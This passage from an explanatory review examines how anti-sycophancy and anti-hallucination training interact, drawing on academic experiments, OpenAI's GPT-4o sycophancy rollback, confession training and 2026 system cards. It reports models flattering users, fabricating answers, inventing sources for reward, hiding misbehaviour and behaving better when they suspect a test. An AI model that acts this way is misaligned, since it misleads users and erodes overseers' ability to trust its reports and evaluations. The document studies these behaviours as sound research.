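Pandey also ran an experiment close to the reverse test, using DPO to train two small models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-IT, on 1,000 pairs of responses to trivia questions. In half the prompts the user proposed a wrong answer, and the chosen response corrected it. In the other half the user was right, and the chosen response agreed, so that the model couldn't succeed by always disagreeing. A sham version of the training used the same prompts but swapped the chosen and rejected responses at random.

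On 50 questions where the user gave a wrong opinion, sycophantic answers fell from 14 to 1 (28% to 2%) in Mistral and from 26 to 14 (52% to 28%) in Gemma. Pandey then trained a probe to tell from the activations whether a user's opinion was wrong, and tested it on true and false statements. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random false statement above a random true one, so guessing gives 0.5.

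| Model | Before training | Anti-sycophancy training | Sham training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

Both changes are within the 0.05 margin that Pandey set beforehand. The training changed what the models said to users with wrong opinions but left the shared signal about as readable as before. The circuit did change somewhat, though. After the training, removing the sycophancy direction from Mistral's activations weakened the model's internal separation of true and false statements by 18%, whereas removing it before the training had not weakened that separation.

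This design can show that anti-sycophancy training needn't erase a model's internal response to falsehood. But Pandey tested a probe rather than counting false claims in the trained models' answers, so the design can't show whether the training makes a model hallucinate more or less. To complete the reverse test, Pandey could have counted the invented facts in biographies written by the three versions of each model.

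### Training for warmth

Training that targets neither sycophancy nor factual error can increase both. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on 1,617 conversations. They had rewritten the assistant's replies in these conversations in a warmer tone while keeping the content. They then tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

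Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', so roughly 4 points of that gap came from extra deference. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness without any false belief.

To check whether fine-tuning itself was the cause, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', which is good evidence that tone mattered in those two models. But a direct, concise style may itself make a model more willing to correct people, so the cold models aren't a neutral comparison.

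In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) used a different control. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on a larger set of 15,870 conversations, with either the original replies or warm versions of them. TriviaQA measures factual recall, and the last column gives the share of answers that didn't side with the user.

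| Model | Training | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Not sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 66% | 74% | 3.7% |
| | Original replies | 64% | 65% | 4.2% |
| | Warm replies | 60% | 65% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 54% | 82% | 6.4% |
| | Original replies | 49% | 73% | 4.1% |
| | Warm replies | 45% | 76% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | None | 49% | 73% | 4.3% |
| | Original replies | 35% | 70% | 2.1% |
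| | Warm replies | 44% | 71% | 3.0% |

Fine-tuning on the original replies did about as much damage as fine-tuning on the warm ones, so Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to the mismatch between chatty training data and factual tests. Their results weaken the case against warmth but don't refute it, because on TriviaQA the warm replies lowered Llama's and Qwen's scores by 4 points more than the original ones did. The sycophancy test is also nearly useless, because the models already sided with the user more than 93% of the time before fine-tuning and could hardly get worse.

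The dispute is a strong argument for using the sham control in an experiment on hallucination. If unrelated fine-tuning can lower factual recall by up to 14 points, researchers who only compare a model before and after training could credit a factuality reward with changes that any training would have caused.

Only one of these experiments used reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward for empathy, which is very different from a reward against false claims. They found slightly more sycophancy, worse factual recall and less honesty about the model's own beliefs, but they did only one run and call it preliminary.

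### Sycophancy carried over by factuality data

Developers could also change sycophancy by accident through the models they use to write training data. DPO raised OLMo 3's sycophancy by passing on the difference in sycophancy between the two models that wrote its response pairs. Blank and colleagues found that six other methods that learn from the contrast between good and bad responses raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did, and that Tülu 3's sycophancy rate more than doubled when they rebuilt its preference data with the same two models.

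A developer trying to reduce hallucination might build preference pairs by taking the chosen answers from a large, accurate model and the rejected ones from a small, error-prone one. In Blank and colleagues' sample, larger models often gave in to pushback more than smaller ones. Training on these pairs would then reinforce deference along with accuracy, and the trained model could state fewer false facts but be easier to talk out of true ones. Nobody has tested this for factuality data, but it is the most concrete reason to expect harm from training against hallucination.

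Searching the data for bad examples wouldn't help much. In OLMo 3's preference data, only 11 conversations included a factual correction by the user, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 pairs that a probe had linked to sycophancy had little effect. Methods like FLAME, which ranks a model's own answers by precision, should carry less of this risk because the same model writes both answers in each pair. A developer who uses two models can measure, before training, how often each gives in.

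### Models that reject correct information

In the reverse direction, researchers have measured a cost. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, introduced SMART, which rewards single steps of reasoning as well as the final answer. A tree search explores several ways to continue the reasoning, with more branches where the model is less certain. Each step earns

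progress = (uncertainty about the answer before the step) − (uncertainty after it),

with uncertainty measured as entropy. A correct final answer earns 1 more.

Beigi and colleagues compute the progress reward from the model's certainty, and a model can be certain of a wrong answer. Suppose a model is split evenly between two answers, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. A step that makes it 90% sure of one answer lowers the uncertainty to 0.47 bits and earns a reward of 0.53. The step earns the same reward whether that answer is correct or is the user's mistake, so only the reward for the final answer distinguishes the two.

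Beigi and colleagues tested whether models trained to resist users also reject good advice. They took 1,000 questions the models had answered wrongly and added to each a tentative hint from the user with the right answer. The table compares how often the models accepted these hints with how often they answered correctly when the user's question contained a mistake.

| Method | Mistral-7B: right despite a mistake | Accepts a correct hint | Qwen2.5-7B: right despite a mistake | Accepts a correct hint |
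|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | – | 11.5% | – |
| Prompt to think step by step | 9.3% | 60.9% | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning against sycophancy | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, reward for the answer only | 31.4% | 35.9% | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 42.6% | 64.8% | 50.3% | 79.6% |

Fine-tuning against sycophancy left Mistral accepting barely a quarter of the correct hints. Beigi and colleagues don't report how often the models accepted them before fine-tuning, so the nearest baseline is the prompted models, which had no extra training. The fine-tuned models' acceptance rates were 27 to 40 percentage points lower than that baseline, with the largest gap in Llama 2. SMART did much better on both measures, which suggests that training a model to resist mistakes doesn't have to make it reject correct hints.

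Accepting more hints may not always be better, though. The hint comes with no evidence, so a model that doesn't know the answer can't tell a good hint from a bad one, and a model that accepted every hint would get a perfect score. Beigi and colleagues also tested only sycophancy, and they list hallucination as future work.

### Giving in to pressure and learning from evidence

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind DCPO, avoided that problem by supplying evidence. In their test, if the model's first answer is right, the user suggests a wrong one and asks, "Are you sure?", and the model should keep its answer. If the first answer is wrong, the model receives a reference note with supporting material and should change its answer. They trained four models with DPO to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or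 to do both.

The table shows the changes, in percentage points, after Llama-3.1-8B was trained only to resist pressure. PopQA consists of questions about obscure people and things, EX-FEVER of claims to verify, and AQuA of numerical problems.

| Test | Gives in to pressure | Learns from a reference note | Learns when the user states the same evidence | Accuracy with no second message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
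| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 | +5.0 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 | +7.8 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 | −7.1 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 | −5.7 |

On EX-FEVER, training made the model far less sycophantic but also much worse at using evidence. Before training, it corrected about 80% of its wrong answers on similar questions after reading the note, so a fall of 53.7 points would leave it correcting only about a quarter. Repeating an answer after reading a note that contradicts it is a faithfulness error, so this is the closest measurement of anti-sycophancy training causing a specific kind of hallucination, although Ma and colleagues don't describe it that way.

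Training against pressure reduced sycophancy in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and test, but in nine of those 12 it made the model worse at learning from at least one form of evidence. In the other four combinations, all with Qwen3-8B, the model gave in more often after training than before.

Factual accuracy without any pressure shows no such pattern. In the 12 combinations where sycophancy fell, accuracy rose in six and fell in six, with changes from +7.8 to −8.5 points and an average of zero. Reducing sycophancy evidently doesn't make a model more accurate in general. However, accuracy is an imperfect measure of hallucination because it doesn't separate a wrong answer from an "I don't know". The experiment also had no sham control, so it's unclear how much of the variation any DPO training would cause.

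There is no direct test of whether training against hallucination changes sycophancy. Training only to accept evidence comes closest, because ignoring a supplied note is a faithfulness error. This training achieved its aim in 13 of the 16 combinations, but in seven of those 13 the model also gave in to bare pressure more often. On TruthfulQA, for example, Llama-3.1 learned from notes 7.8 points more often and gave in to pressure 20.7 points more often, but on PopQA it gave in 26.4 points less often. Teaching a model to trust text in its prompt can evidently also make it trust the user more, as the theory suggests for a careless faithfulness reward, but it doesn't always.

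Ma and colleagues found that many of the same neurons and attention heads drove both kinds of change, and that the corresponding directions inside the models partly overlapped. Removing this overlap before steering made the steering somewhat more selective on TruthfulQA in some models.

Training on both kinds of example together worked better in some cases. Llama-3.1 gave in to pressure 46.9 points less often on PopQA, learned from notes 13.5 points more often, and its initial accuracy rose by 5.6 points. Across all the models, the mixture failed to improve both behaviours in seven of the 16 combinations, three of them with Qwen3-8B, which had rarely given in before training. For a factuality reward, the equivalent mixture would include users who are wrong, users who are right and users who bring evidence, and would apply the same truth check to all of them. A policy could then gain little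 reward by always agreeing or never changing its answer.

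## What have AI developers tried, and what do their released models show?

AI companies train the same models against both hallucination and sycophancy, on a much larger scale than the academic experiments, and they choose what to publish about it. OpenAI has described more of its methods than most, so its documents are the main evidence on training. Evidence on released models also comes from Anthropic and outside researchers.

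### Two kinds of data for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) separates open-domain hallucinations, which are roughly factuality errors, from closed-domain hallucinations, which are roughly faithfulness errors. OpenAI collected different data for each.

For open-domain errors, OpenAI gathered ChatGPT responses that users had flagged as false, along with new labelled comparisons between responses. For closed-domain errors, it used GPT-4 to produce the data. GPT-4 answered a prompt, listed the hallucinations in its answer, rewrote the answer without them, and checked the new version. If the check found no hallucinations, OpenAI kept the original and the rewrite as a comparison pair. Otherwise the process repeated, up to five times. For example, if a summary of a note on Marie Curie included her death in 1934, which the note didn't mention, GPT-4 could find the addition by rereading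 the note and then delete it.

This division of labour makes sense because checking a summary against its source requires only careful reading, whereas a model that has learned something false about the world will probably repeat the mistake when it checks its own answer.

OpenAI trained the reward model on both kinds of data. It separated the two kinds of error when it collected the data, but it doesn't describe separate rewards for them like those Wu and colleagues used.

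OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. But GPT-4 was also a much more capable model, so these gains can't be attributed to the two datasets. OpenAI also credits its work on hallucination with raising accuracy on TruthfulQA from about 30% for an earlier version to about 60%. That comparison is more relevant, but it doesn't separate the effects of the two datasets either.

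### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote, including harmful plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

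To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main reward gives a response that corrects the user 0.5 points more than one that agrees, and the thumbs-up signal gives the agreeing response 1 point more. If the main reward has 90% of the weight and the thumbs-up signal has 10%, the correcting response scores 0.35 points higher overall. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the agreeing response scores 0.1 points higher. Once the agreeing response scores higher, the theory of approval-driven drift predicts that the model will agree with users more often.

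OpenAI missed the problem because none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The new version did well in standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it, which isn't surprising if its fault was a tendency to please users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try updates early and comment on them. It also said that behaviour problems, including hallucination and deception, could now block a release even when other metrics looked good.

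The episode is good evidence that a change in training can quickly make a widely used model more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence that thumbs-up ratings in particular were the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a version of the model with only that signal removed.

### GPT-5's sycophancy reward

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored its next major model's responses for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use, then used the scores as a reward signal in training.

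On OpenAI's offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052, and the GPT-5 version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early measurements of real conversations, GPT-5 gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. The results from real conversations matter more, because a model trained to lower a score can do well on a similar test without changing much elsewhere.

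Hallucination also fell in GPT-5. OpenAI estimated that the share of factual claims containing an error was 26% lower in the standard GPT-5 than in GPT-4o, and 65% lower in the reasoning version than in o3, an earlier reasoning model. So a developer can reduce both sycophancy and hallucination in one generation. But GPT-5 differed from its predecessors in many other ways, and the system card doesn't report results for a version trained without the sycophancy reward. Comparing GPT-5 with such a version could show whether the reward helped factuality, harmed it or made no difference.

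OpenAI treated deception as a third problem. It gave the reasoning model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, such as ones that needed a broken browsing tool, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. When OpenAI removed the images from prompts that asked about them, o3 still answered as if it could see them about 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version.

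An answer about a missing image is a confident fabrication, so this training also targets a kind of hallucination. It resembles an abstention reward but is easier to apply correctly, because the trainer has removed the image and knows that declining is right. To reward "I don't know" on an ordinary factual question, a trainer has to estimate whether the model knew the answer.

### Rewarding the confession separately

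In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to get honest reports even from a model that had behaved badly. They trained a version of GPT-5's reasoning model to answer a request and then write a separate confession, in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, states whether its answer followed them, and notes any uncertainty.

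A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and what the model confesses never lowers the reward for its answer. Suppose a model invents a source for a biography because sourced biographies score higher. If admitting this lost the model its reward for the answer, training would favour hiding it. With separate rewards, the model keeps the answer's reward and gets more for admitting that it invented the source. DCPO similarly separates the rewards for reasoning and stated confidence.

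Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure counts all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. It would have failed to confess 22% of its misbehaviour if it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, or 44% if it had misbehaved in 10%.

The method also doesn't prevent the original error, and it can't expose one that the model doesn't detect. If a model has learned that Curie won her second prize in 1910, even an honest confession will omit the mistake. Joglekar and colleagues attribute many of the missed confessions to this kind of genuine confusion. Confessions are therefore more promising against shortcuts and guesses that the model could detect than against gaps in its knowledge. They should also help with sycophancy when a model repeats a user's mistake despite detecting it, but only if someone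 reads the confession.

### What the 2026 system cards measure

A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests factuality on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged an error. It measures how often the new answer contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when it had little time to reason, and was less likely to repeat the flagged errors.

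OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination and don't show how often errors occur in normal use. Selecting them this way can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but mostly different questions. On a test made only of the older model's mistakes, the newer one will look far more accurate. How much this helped Astra depends on how many of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a number the card doesn't include.

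The card also covers GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI added later in September. It too made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it wrote much less. On HealthBench, its answers averaged 977 characters, compared with 1,764 for the older model. Before any adjustment for length, it scored 47.1, compared with the older model's 55.6. OpenAI attributes the lower score to shorter answers that covered fewer of the details the test scores.

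Shorter answers could explain part of the drop in errors, since fewer claims mean fewer chances of a mistake. The card doesn't give answer lengths for the flagged conversations, so the size of this effect is unknown. Answer length is less likely to explain Astra's improvement, since Astra's HealthBench answers were as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's and scored slightly higher.

The card's hallucination and deception sections don't give a sycophancy score. Anthropic publishes more on how its models respond to users' mistakes. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, compares that model with the best earlier Claude model on each test. The table also includes the result of a simple OpenAI test in which a task requires web search but the search tool doesn't work.

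| Behaviour | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on SimpleQA Verified (factual questions) | about 46% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 70.2% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Correct on 100Q-Hard (factual questions) | about 41% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 60.1% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Honest about a false premise | 76.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 80.0% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Honest under pressure (MASK) | 95.4% (Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5) | 95.4% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
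| Admits that it lacks a tool | 61.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 84.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Notices that context is missing | 80.8% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 93.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Admits that search isn't working | 22.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 98.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Claude's factual knowledge improved far more than its willingness to challenge a user. Correct answers on SimpleQA Verified rose by about 24 percentage points, while honesty about false premises rose by 4 points and honesty under pressure didn't change. The 4-point rise may not mean Claude became less deferential, because a model that knows more facts will recognise more false premises. Claude Opus 4.7, also from April 2026, falls between the two models in the third row. It rejected 77.2% of false premises, according to the news report *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026).

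The same report describes Anthropic's hallucination rates as similar to OpenAI's, which for GPT-5.2 were 5.8% of responses with browsing and 10.9% without. The comparison means little, because the companies use different questions and graders. Even one company's results can change a lot between versions of a test. When OpenAI first published the result for the broken search tool, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem 10 times as often as Astra. After OpenAI slightly revised the test, Sol failed to mention it 77.8% of the time and Astra 1.6%, a ratio of nearly 50. Astra did better in both versions, but the exact ratio isn't very reliable.

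OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with both models. A monitoring model flagged 13.6% of Astra's responses for minor misbehaviour, compared with 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the categories that fell included deception and concealed uncertainty. These tasks were closer to real work than a test built to provoke lies. But Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, the most serious flags were still about 57% less common with Astra, so test awareness doesn't seem to explain that part of the improvement.

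Anthropic reports that hallucination and sycophancy both "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, compared with Sonnet 4.6. "Wet blanket" responses (replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising) became slightly more common. This is a plausible side effect of training against flattery, and most sycophancy tests would miss it because they measure only unwarranted agreement. But Anthropic compared two finished models, so the increase could have another cause.

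Models from different developers also differ in how often they abstain. On AA-Omniscience, an outside test, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to nearly nine in ten of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 came out in the same month, so progress over time doesn't fully explain the gap between them. The gap may come from different rewards for abstaining, or from differences in data, instructions or knowledge.

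### Fewer invented references, more approval

In November 2026, news outlets reported an analysis by Stanford University researchers that seems to show a trade-off. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which relays a report in *Nature*, the researchers collected 50 widely cited quirks and faults of language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025. They then gave the original prompts to 20 models released from mid-2024 to late 2026.

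Nearly half of the traits had mostly disappeared from the newer models, which almost never invented academic references. Three had become stronger. The newer models approved of users' preferences more often, more strongly preferred their own writing to that of people and other models, and were worse at producing random numbers. The analysis is a blog post and hasn't been peer reviewed.

The traits that disappeared lasted about 16 months on average after a paper first described them. That average probably excludes the traits that persist, because about 60% of all the traits were still noticeable two years after publication, according to Vladimir Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), an article in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*.

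The correlation between fewer invented references and more approval doesn't show that training against invented references made the models more approving, because any steady fall correlates with any steady rise. Suppose invented references drop from 30% to 15% to 1% over three years, while approval rises from 50% to 60% to 70%. The correlation is almost exactly −1, and it would be just as strong if the two trends were unrelated. Over the same period, developers also changed the models' size, training data and reasoning, and how much the models learned from users' ratings. Any of these changes could have affected one trait or both.

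The two trends may come from different models. If one company's models stopped inventing references while another's became more approving, the averages would show both changes even though no company's models had changed in both ways. A better check would be to compare models released at about the same time and see whether those that invent the fewest references are also the most approving. Differences between companies could still explain such a pattern, and 20 models are few for this test.

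Researchers tend to write about a fault when it is striking, so the fault will often look weaker when the same prompts are tried again, even without targeted training. Developers may also have trained on the best-known prompts, such as the request to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Invented references have nearly disappeared under the original prompts, and such a large change is unlikely to be an accident, but they may not be as rare with other requests. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University quoted by UA.News, points out that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023. He thinks this is probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

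Different measures may explain why approval rose while OpenAI and Anthropic both report less sycophancy. A model can approve of a user's preference without saying anything false, while many developers' tests check for excessive praise or agreement with mistakes. OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, which was already known for flattery.

Another Stanford team, led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky, studied how often AI models approve of users' actions. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes their results for 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

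The team also ran experiments with 2,405 participants. A single sycophantic exchange made people up to 28% less willing to apologise or repair a conflict, yet they consistently preferred the sycophantic models. A company that trains on such preferences will reward sycophancy, and a reward for factual accuracy won't counteract it, because a statement like "you did what was right for you" makes no factual claim to check. The study covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether sycophancy is rising.

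### What outsiders can't check

OpenAI hasn't published the weight it gave to thumbs-up ratings in GPT-4o or to the sycophancy score in GPT-5, so nobody outside the company can calculate which responses the combined reward favoured. Baichuan's report on its medical model, however, gives the formula for combining the factuality penalty with the task reward.

Developers also rarely publish training runs with one reward removed, or sham controls. System cards compare one product with the next, and the products differ in many ways, from pretraining data to default answer length. Outsiders can test the finished models but can't rerun the training.

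OpenAI could provide some useful evidence without training a new model. It presumably still has the versions of GPT-4o from just before and just after the April 2025 update, which shared much of their training but differed greatly in sycophancy. It could give both versions the same factual questions and count the wrong answers and abstentions. The update's fresher data and other changes would complicate the result, but the two versions are far more alike than GPT-4o and GPT-5.
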